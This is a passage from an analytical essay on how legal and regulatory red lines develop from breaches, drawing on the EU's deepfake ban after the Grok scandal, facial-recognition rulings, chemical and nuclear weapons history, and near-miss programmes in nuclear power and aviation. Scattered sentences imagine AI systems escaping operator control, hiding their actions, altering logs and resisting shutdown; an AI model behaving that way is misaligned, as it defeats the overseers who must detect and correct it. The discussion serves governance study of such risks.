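A scandal broke that pattern for one practice. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three had lifted their blocks by 2 February. By early February, British regulators were investigating X, the social network where Grok operates, and in March the city of Baltimore sued xAI.

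On 7 May, negotiators for the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to add a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide, describes it as the first expansion of Article 5 since the Act's adoption. The ban covers any AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

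Legislators took about four months from xAI's restriction to agree on the ban and less than eleven to put it into effect. The four court cases took 22 to 62 months from the event or complaint that started each one.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Grok. Several respondents to the Commission's mid-2025 consultation had already raised AI-generated nude images, and the Commission had found similar harms in incident reports from before June 2025. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary of the Commission's review, describes the absence of a ban on such systems as a potential regulatory gap. Legislators also had a suitable bill in progress, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act to delay some of its other requirements. Grok probably made a known problem urgent when it was easy to fix. Without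 the bill, the change would surely have taken longer.

The ban applies to the tool as well as the images. Companies may not put such a system on the EU market, and nobody may use one there. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough. So legislators learned from survivable breaches and wrote a rule that applies before anyone has made an image. It is still unclear whether a developer breaches the ban if a user tricks its general-purpose chatbot into undressing one person. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and regulators and courts will have to decide whatever the guidelines leave out.

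### Why these cases keep coming

Many organisations use similar systems on many people. Any police force can buy facial recognition, and any lender can use a credit score. The number of uses matters because only a tiny share of them reach a judge. In South Wales, around 500,000 scanned faces led to one claim. On Kaplow's reasoning, such frequent use also makes a precise rule worth writing. A red line against building a pathogen for mass killing would, with luck, never be breached. A mass killing would be much more likely than a scanned face to lead to a court case, if courts still existed, but nobody could expect a series of such cases.

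The cases also need someone who can sue. Bridges had the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. In the Netherlands, most people whose data the government analysed could not have known about it, so it mattered that the Hague court let interest groups bring a claim, though it ruled the two individuals' claims inadmissible. The court put the winning side's recoverable costs at only €3,250.51, although the lawyers' real bills were presumably higher.

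Each harm was small enough that the claimant could pursue the case for years. Bridges lost some privacy, OQ lost a loan, and Glukhin lost €283 and some of his liberty. The harms also left the courts working as usual, so judges in Luxembourg could still hear OQ's case five years after she lost the loan.

Finally, judges could work out what had happened, or could hold gaps in the evidence against the government. Glukhin's lawyers had dated police reports and camera screenshots. Where the police had left no record, the judges drew an inference from Russia's silence. The Hague court went further and treated the fact that SyRI could not be checked as a reason to rule against the state. An AI system that hid its actions might leave investigators much less evidence, and it might also alter the logs. Judges could still hold missing evidence against the developer, but that would settle who was responsible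 without revealing how the system had escaped control, which the next developer would need to know.

### How long one line took to become usable

Live facial recognition in public places is a fair test of how quickly case law develops. South Wales Police began using it in May 2017, and the two leading rulings, *Bridges* and *Glukhin*, followed within about six years. They built on at least two earlier Strasbourg rulings, the 2008 fingerprint ruling and *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* in February 2020, which held that police interfere with private life when they store photographs to which they could apply facial recognition. That makes at least four cases in just under 15 years. The AI Act's ban came into force in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, more than nine years after the first deployment in Wales.

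Police in Europe now have quite a lot of guidance on facial recognition. They need clear rules on where the cameras go and who is on the watchlist, and they may not use the software to track down a peaceful protester over an administrative offence. At least in England and Wales, they must also check it for bias instead of assuming it is fair. In the EU, the AI Act confines live use by police to a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. But the rulings don't settle how serious an offence must be before police can scan a whole shopping street for the offender.

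The cases also account for only part of this guidance. The Commission proposed restricting live facial recognition in April 2021, two years before the *Glukhin* ruling. Legislators drew the more exact line partly by considering what the technology could do, without waiting for courts to work through the possibilities.

Live facial recognition in Moscow grew from about 3,000 cameras in September 2017 to more than 220,000 in 2022, before the European Court had ruled on Glukhin's claim. The delay did not prevent a precedent, because the court could still rule in 2023. For a red line against loss of control, a court might no longer be able to do anything about a breach after six years of increasingly capable systems.

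### Irreparable harms, weakened courts and missing cases

This makes the survivable cases look safer than they are. Some of their harms are irreparable, as when surveillance leads to persecution or a wrongful arrest makes someone lose their job and family. Suicide is the clearest example. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits alleging that chatbots had led teenagers to kill themselves. For those families, the deaths are as final as deaths in a global catastrophe would be. A judge could have ruled on what a chatbot company owes a child in distress, but a settlement ends a case without such a ruling.

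This weakens the idea that case-by-case development is simply the right method for survivable harms. If a legislature can foresee that chatbots will encourage some teenagers to kill themselves, it has a strong reason to write the rule before the first death, even though the legal system would easily survive waiting. The moral objection to learning from harm to victims applies to both survivable and unrecoverable breaches, but waiting for an unrecoverable breach would also fail as a way of learning.

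Surveillance challenges the contrast more directly, because it may damage the institutions that are supposed to judge it. The European Court warned that using facial recognition against protesters could discourage people from speaking and assembling. Fewer protests would mean fewer claimants, and a government that can identify its critics may also find it easier to control its judges. Moscow's courts had already summarily dismissed Glukhin's complaints about how the police identified him. Russia stopped communicating with the European Court in March 2022, the month the Council of Europe expelled it, so by 2023 the court could declare a breach but had little hope of making Russia respond.

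For people in Moscow, this comes close to an unrecoverable breach, because the domestic courts would not enforce the limit and the foreign court was unable to. It also resembles the slow capture that Gruetzemacher describes. But judges outside Russia could still rule on the breach, and police forces elsewhere could learn from it. Neither would be possible if the loss of control were worldwide.

The legal record also omits harms that nobody takes to court. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite 362 reported incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, and other incidents go unreported. Someone who never learns that a risk model flagged her cannot sue, and poor claimants may settle because they need the money. The case law therefore reflects who found out and could afford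 to keep litigating, as well as which harms were worst. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Regulators in many places would thus have few red lines on system behaviour to apply, even if AI systems often misbehaved in small ways.

Two of the rulings are more useful for catastrophic red lines because neither depended on proof that the technology had harmed somebody in the way the judges feared. In *Bridges*, the police breached a duty by failing to check for bias that may not have existed. In the SyRI case, the state lost because nobody could verify its system. Human-rights courts can also act before a harm occurs, as the European Court did in the extradition case *Soering* and does through interim measures. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that cannot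 show how it would detect a system trying to escape its control, but it would first need a law that imposes such a duty and lets someone sue over it. Even then, its rulings would clarify which checks a developer owes the public, but not how much autonomy a system can have before people lose control of it.

The EU's procedure for adding bans is less suited to that task. The Commission considers extending Article 5 when it has substantial evidence that the existing bans fail to address new or emerging practices, and it had plenty for sexualised deepfakes. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently and decided to monitor the issue. That may be right, and the AI Act has separate duties for models that pose systemic risks. But if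 those laws turn out to be inadequate, the evidence might come from the failure of a power grid. A country could survive that, and the EU could then amend the list. If the harm came from an AI system that nobody could shut down, the evidence would arrive too late to help anyone write a ban.

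## The historical record: weapons of mass killing with many, few or no breaches

Governments have drawn lines against mass killing before. They restricted gas warfare in 1899, but armies then used gas on an enormous scale, and diplomats have rewritten the ban several times since. Nuclear weapons have been used in only two attacks, both in August 1945. The two histories show how breaches taught governments what to prohibit, and what governments relied on when they had almost no breaches to learn from.

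### Ypres and the Geneva Protocol

The 1899 declaration, agreed at a peace conference in The Hague, banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released about 160 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied lines, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU's security research institute (EUISS). The troops used cylinders rather than projectiles and let the wind carry the gas, which killed more than 1,000 soldiers.

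Germany denied breaking the ban, arguing that the text did not cover cylinders and that France had used gas first (*Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I*). The second claim had some basis, as the French army had been using tear-gas rifle grenades since August 1914, though 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* calls them extremely ineffective. In the House of Commons that May, a British minister conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but he thought it was obviously aimed at the gas rather than the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915).

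A court could have settled this question, like that of the driver with the broken headlamp, but no court heard it, and the Allies answered with gas of their own. Because nobody judged the first big breach, it weakened the red line. By 1918, field commanders could order gas shells without asking their superiors, and soldiers at the front were constantly breathing traces of gas. Nearly 100,000 people died, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office.

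The ban on gas might have remained limited. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 concluded that states could practicably ban gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would have left armies free to gas each other. The American delegation overrode its own experts by appealing to public opinion, and one of its members, Elihu Root, proposed a full ban in words taken from the Versailles peace treaty. The resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it, but delegates in Geneva reused the wording on gas in 1925. The Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it also covers gas released from cylinders.

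The Protocol also bans germ warfare, though the delegates had hardly any cases to learn from. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski noticed that the draft had dropped bacteriological weapons and argued for restoring them. He said that gas usually disperses quickly and stays in a limited area, but germs multiply, so an army that released a few could not confine the epidemic to its enemy. The American delegate had no instructions on the subject and accepted the amendment on the spot (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). One speech was enough to secure a ban before germ weapons were widely used, probably in part because no army yet depended on them.

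### Halabja and the 1993 Convention

The new wording left large gaps. Zanders explains that the parties to the Protocol made promises only to each other. A state could still gas a colony, an insurgent group or a country that had not joined, and if one party used gas, its victim could use gas in return. Many governments explicitly reserved that right when they joined. The Protocol also did not ban making or storing the weapons. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe did not gas each other on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation may explain that as well as the law does. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate.

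Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s on a scale not seen since the First World War. In March 1988, Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin, killing around 5,000 people, according to Peace Magazine. Halabja is in Iraq, and a treaty between states about conduct in war does not clearly protect a government's own citizens.

The UN Security Council responded with a resolution that May, after two weeks of diplomacy. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* says the resolution "blamed nobody". A second resolution in August, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly whenever a member state alleged chemical warfare, but it still did not name Iraq as the culprit. In 2010, an Iraqi tribunal sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had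 directed the Halabja attack, to death for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, rewrote the earlier prohibition. It binds each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess or use chemical weapons, or to prepare to use them. This removes the right to retaliate in kind and protects a state's own citizens. Members must also destroy their stocks. The Convention now has 193 members, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

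Halabja was only part of the reason states agreed to ban chemical weapons. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since the 1970s, and the United States proposed a blueprint in 1984. EUISS says only that the Iran–Iraq war added urgency to the talks. The end of the Cold War surely helped too.

The chemical attacks of the 1980s also revealed little about where the red line should be. Delegates in 1925 had already seen that banning only use would leave countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one, and that only a ban on production would remove the threat, but they had no mandate to agree to one. League of Nations committees worked out the central definition of the Chemical Weapons Convention by the early 1930s. So governments knew most of what a good ban needed 60 years before they adopted one. The later breaches mainly created the political will to act, and perhaps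 also showed that investigators needed a standing right to inspect.

This complicates the case for learning red lines from precedent. If theory and committee work can supply most of a red line's content, a society could in principle write a good one before any breach. But the history of chemical weapons suggests that it may not do so until thousands of people have died.

### Syria and the return of chlorine

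The definition the League's committees devised is called the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in suitable types and quantities. The Convention also has schedules, which list chemicals that need special monitoring. Chlorine is not on them, because factories make tens of millions of tonnes of it a year.

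The civil war in Syria tested both the ban and the definition. In August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed at least several hundred people and, by the US government's estimate, more than 1,400. Syria joined the Convention that October under a US-Russian deal and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Government helicopters then began dropping barrels of chlorine. Although chlorine is not listed in the Convention's schedules, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, investigated and confirmed chlorine attacks. According to EUISS, Russia favours a narrow reading in which the ban covers little beyond the scheduled chemicals.

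A century after Ypres, governments were again arguing about whether the ban covered chlorine. This time, the text was much clearer and an international body could apply it to the facts. That is closer to case-by-case development than anything in 1915 or 1988. In June 2018, member states also gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators, after Russia had blocked the body that previously did so. The following year, they added Novichok nerve agents to the schedules in response to an attempted assassination in Salisbury, England, where one bystander died.

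The ban is now far more precise than it was in 1899, but the Convention came 78 years after Ypres. UNODA counts more than a million chemical casualties worldwide since the First World War. No state collapsed because of gas, and diplomats could still meet in Geneva or Paris after each attack. The chance that a breach is unrecoverable, *q* in the earlier notation, was close to zero.

### Nuclear restraint without a line of rulings

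The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The world survived those attacks and could have judged them, but the victors did not put themselves on trial. In 1963, a Tokyo court ruled in a case brought by survivors that the bombings had violated international law. It awarded the survivors nothing, and its ruling did not bind any state that had nuclear weapons.

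Restraint grew mostly from other experiences, including nuclear tests. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Protests against fallout spread, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other agreements kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, Latin America and the seabed, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited who could acquire them. Governments could negotiate and enforce these upstream prohibitions without waiting for anyone to use a bomb.

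A norm against using nuclear weapons developed alongside the treaties. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls it the nuclear taboo and argues that it helped restrain American leaders who considered nuclear strikes in Korea and Vietnam. The main rival explanation is fear of retaliation. This explains restraint in Vietnam less well, because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, though its Soviet ally did. Both probably mattered, but nobody can test how much each contributed.

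### What the International Court of Justice could not decide

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some states wanted the Court to refuse because the question was abstract and did not arise from an actual dispute. The Court answered in July 1996, and its opinion is about the closest the world has come to testing how law handles a catastrophic red line without cases to draw on.

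The judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously on the general principle that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the court's opinion, records that they then split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The court concluded that use would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

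Missing facts were a large part of the judges' reasoning. Britain had suggested that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill comparatively few civilians. But the International Court of Justice (1996) observed that no state defending limited use had described the precise circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. The judges therefore had no sufficient basis for accepting the argument for limited use, and they also lacked the "elements" to conclude that using nuclear weapons would break the law in every circumstance.

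A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. Opponents of nuclear weapons cited 50 years without a nuclear attack as evidence of such a belief. Several states replied that circumstances which might justify use had "fortunately not arisen". The judges could not find a customary ban because states were too deeply divided over whether non-use reflected a legal obligation. An unbroken record of restraint can come from a rule, from fear or from good fortune, and a court cannot tell which from the record alone.

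A real case might not have resolved the matter. The right of self-defence conflicted with the laws of war, and Judge Fleischhauer thought the two had equal rank, so more facts would not have shown which should prevail. The dissenters also disagreed with each other. Three voted that international law already contained a universal ban, while Vice-President Schwebel objected that the court had found "no opinion" to offer on the supreme issue of the age. But a case would at least have forced the judges to reach a decision. As it was, Judge Guillaume inferred that states remain free to act where the law has no rule, and President Bedjaoui insisted that the opinion should not be read that way.

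The open question concerned the exception a frightened government would be most likely to invoke. An AI red line could fail at the same point. A government might accept that nobody should release a system people cannot reliably shut down, and still want to release one because it believes a rival is about to win a war. If the red line's text does not rule out this exception, a court will have no past case to help it decide whether the emergency justifies one.

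### False alarms in 1962, 1983 and 1995

States learned from nuclear crises, but mostly how to avoid a war nobody wanted. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but others, including the senior officer Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Submariners' accounts differ on how close he came to firing it.

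In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, because messages between their leaders had taken hours during the crisis. The test ban followed in August. Neither was a response to the submarine incident, which became widely known only decades later.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, thought the Soviet system was then primed to expect an attack and retaliate quickly. Russia's mission to the UN has maintained that no single source of data could have led to a launch, since commanders also needed confirmation from radar and other systems.

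The Soviet Union kept the alarm secret until the 1990s, so its own engineers could correct the system but nobody else could learn from the mistake. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to open centres for exchanging information on nuclear risks, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other of missile launches, but a wider fear of accidental war prompted both agreements.

The third alarm came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a rocket that resembled an American submarine missile. It was a Norwegian research rocket studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase. Some analysts regard this as the closest Russia came to a launch, while others think the danger was slight, because relations with the United States were good and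 the rocket was soon clearly heading away from Russia. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

When these events led to any change, it was to improve telephones, notices and warning systems. They did little to settle when a nuclear attack would be lawful, because in none of them did anyone launch one and claim it was justified.

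### Whether the record shows skill or luck

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be weak evidence of how well any of this worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and if the chance of nuclear war has been 1% a year since then, the world had a 46% chance of avoiding one for these 77 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only a constant annual chance above about 3.8%, or one war every 26 years on average. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in the next century is 63%.

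This calculation is discouraging even without the anthropic shadow. The false alarms could show that the safeguards work, since somebody caught each mistake, or that peace has depended on who happened to be on duty. The treaties and the taboo may still have achieved something, but the luck objection means that a regulator cannot copy the nuclear arrangements for AI on the assumption that they passed a test.

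### What carries over to AI

For mass killing with AI, the chemical record is the more relevant precedent as long as the weapon does not keep spreading after its release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 13 people. It had hoped to make 80 tonnes but managed only kilograms. If an AI system had helped its chemists solve their production problems, the attack might have killed thousands, but the breach would still have been survivable. Legislators can act before such an attack. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes. The chemical attacks at Ypres and Halabja would both have exceeded the threshold for deaths many times over.

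Pathogens fit the pattern of chemical weapons less well, for the reason Sosnkowski gave in 1925. An outbreak can grow long after the attacker has stopped. Mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, could be worse than any natural disease, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. A society might learn from the first engineered epidemic, but it could not count on the epidemic doing no more harm than past gas attacks.

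A red line against total catastrophe has no past breaches to learn from, and even the comparison with nuclear weapons overstates how much a first loss of control over AI could teach. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the weapon does and left the world able to respond. A worldwide loss of control has no equivalent, because a version small enough to survive might look more like a software fault than a warning. Nuclear weapons also stay in their silos until people decide to launch them. Petrov had time to doubt his screen partly for that reason, and partly because the supposed attack was half an hour away. An AI system already acting against its operators might not give them time to deliberate.

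## Near misses in nuclear power and aviation, and how people read them

Civilian industries have had more practice than armies at learning from near misses. American aviation and nuclear power each set up a system to study them in the 1970s, in both cases after an early warning had failed to reach the people who needed it.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut the flow of water to one of the steam generators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Less heat could then leave the reactor, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open, so the reactor began losing coolant. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. They apparently took this to mean that the reactor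 had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing what it had lost. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a backup valve and the leak stopped. The reactor had been running at 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, compares the event with one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which began in almost exactly the same way. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but was running close to full power. Its relief valve also stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They too worried about the rising level, and they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less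 than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours and wrecked much of the core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion.

Several people had recognised the danger, but nobody passed their warnings on to the plants. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had investigated the Davis-Besse event. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that it was quite possible, "perhaps" probable, that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, worked out the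 problem independently and sent his analysis to both organisations.

At Babcock & Wilcox, the proposed new instructions stalled when the department that dealt with customers asked whether leaving the pumps on might overfill the system and got no answer. The NRC was mostly concerned with large pipe breaks and had paid little attention to small leaks. Yet the government's 1974 Reactor Safety Study had already calculated that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do the same damage. The President's Commission observed that, on the study's figures, the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the roughly 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) that its plants had by then completed. The operators at Three Mile Island had not heard of the study's findings or of the near miss that had shown the same danger.

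They would have heard of it a year later. In February 1980, an electrical fault at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, opened the relief valve and disabled or distorted about 70% of one set of instruments. The operator left the emergency pumps running, having decided that there was too little information to justify turning them off. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was safe. It seems to have taken an accident to teach operators what engineers had known since 1977.

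### How the NRC scores a near miss

After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to look for events like the one at Davis-Besse. A precursor is an event that brought a plant partway to core damage by removing some of the safeguards that keep the fuel from overheating. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts find and score precursors.

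Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest, and a rough calculation is often enough to show that an event was minor. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened. Whatever failed in the event counts as failed in the model, while every safeguard that worked or wasn't needed keeps some chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

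Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The analyst treats both events as certain because they have happened. The other generator would fail 5% of the time, and a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity would fail 2% of the time. If either one is enough to keep the core safe, the chance of damage was 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. A real model includes far more combinations of failures, as well as the chance that the operators repair something in time.

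A near miss often involves no dramatic event. For example, a nuclear plant might discover during a routine test that a generator has been broken for three months. An analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those months, allowing for storms that could have occurred.

The NRC compares the result with fixed thresholds:

| Probability of core damage | Classification |
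|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The lowest threshold can be higher for events that shut a reactor down, so that routine shutdowns do not qualify. The plant's owner gets 30 days to dispute the facts or the modelling, and the NRC then publishes its analysis.

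This is close to a court's work, in that an official body establishes what happened, hears the operator's side, applies a standing test and publishes its finding, though no one has been hurt. The findings improve the models, and therefore the NRC's knowledge of which faults bring a plant near the line. But they don't make the test more precise, as rulings on careless driving do for the legal standard, because the thresholds were exact from the start.

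According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that none of the reports covered. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that the country had 95 operating reactors in March 2026. At that fleet size, 74 in a decade is about one precursor for every 13 reactor-years. The NRC lists more than 50 significant precursors since 1969, but the latest was in 2002, when Davis-Besse was found to have a corroded reactor lid.

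### From near misses to a rate

Near misses let analysts estimate the rate of a disaster that has not yet happened, which is useful to anyone worried about unrecoverable breaches. Suppose a country's plants have run for 100 reactor-years without a meltdown. Counting meltdowns gives an implausible rate of zero, and at the usual 95% confidence level the record rules out only rates above about 3 per 100 reactor-years. Now suppose that ten events in those years each left a 1% chance of a meltdown. Together they account for 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected meltdowns in 100 reactor-years, or one per 1,000 reactor-years.

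The clean record is consistent with this estimate, because ten events that each had a 1% chance of ending badly would all end safely about 90% of the time. The society in the earlier calculation could not estimate *q* from its unbroken run of survival, but it would learn much more if it could score each near miss this way.

The American record allows a rough check of the method. The NRC's list contains about three dozen significant precursors from July 1969 to January 1979, and their probabilities of core damage add up to roughly 0.95, or about one expected case. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The match is partly luck. Two events contributed nearly three-quarters of the total: a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which the NRC scored at 4 in 10, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, at 3 in 10. The NRC also scored the events after the accident,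 when analysts knew which sequences to take seriously. Still, someone who had added up these probabilities in early 1979 would have been far less surprised by the accident than someone who had counted meltdowns.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction, and some of the errors are hard to see from inside the system.

Events that nobody notices or reports aren't counted, so the rate looks too low. The NRC thinks it probably undercounted precursors from the 1970s and 1980s, because its screening at the time typically ignored the failure of one piece of equipment if a duplicate still worked. Models can also leave out routes to disaster. The Browns Ferry fire, which has the highest score on the NRC's list, began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and the flames spread along the cables that controlled the safety systems. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires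 inside the plant, so analysts have to judge that risk separately.

Double counting pushes the estimate up. If a generator is broken for three months and a storm hits in the second month, adding a score for the outage to a score for the storm counts the same danger twice. The NRC avoids this by using only the higher score. A rate based on past events also overstates the present risk when engineers have since fixed the faults those events exposed, although the repairs may introduce new faults.

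A few events can dominate the result. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk.

Analysts must also decide which parts of an event were luck. They scored the 1977 event at Davis-Besse at 1 in 1,000, which looks low, since the same kind of event destroyed a similar reactor 18 months later. Davis-Besse was in less danger because it was running at 9% power. But the valve could as easily have stuck at full power, and the memo's author thought core damage might then have been probable. When a hurricane cut the power to St Lucie in Florida in September 1979, the reactor was shut down, but the analysts assumed a 75% chance that it could have been running. The facts of an event don't determine how much of it to hold fixed, so analysts in effect decide how near the miss was, and their choice can change the score many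 times over.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has a case similar to Davis-Besse. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport when its crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way at night and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

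The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by inviting people to report such incidents. Few pilots wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports for the FAA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts remove names and other identifying facts, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and put the account in a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

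The FAA may not use the reports to take action against the people who file them, except where the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the person has had no other in the past five years. The finding of a violation still stands. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and around 100,000 a year in recent years.

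This arrangement conflicts with an idea from the economics of liability, that courts could punish near misses heavily while the wrongdoer can still pay. Heavy penalties would give companies a reason to avoid near misses, but also to hide them. American aviation gives up some deterrence to get information about near misses. That is probably a good trade where most mistakes are honest and a worse one where a company takes risks deliberately, which is why the waiver excludes deliberate violations.

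NASA's two million aviation reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake occurs. Reporting is voluntary, so a sudden increase may mean more danger or just more people willing to report. The reports are good for discovering hazards, such as a badly drawn approach chart, while the NRC's scores are meant to measure how dangerous each near miss at a nuclear plant was.

Collecting reports of near misses doesn't guarantee that companies act on them either. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study of American airlines by three risk researchers, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies'. Airlines also improved after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after those where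 the danger was less clear. An airline has most to learn from the less obvious cases, because it already knows that something like an engine fire is dangerous. The researchers suggest that apparent success makes managers complacent, so they stick to existing routines and stop looking for improvements.

### Two readings of the same escape

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations can learn when they have very few events to study. One way is to learn more from each event, by recording more of its details and having people with different interests interpret it. Another is to also study events that nearly happened or could have happened. What did happen is only one of many possible outcomes, and an organisation that studies only that outcome misses most of what it could learn from the situation.

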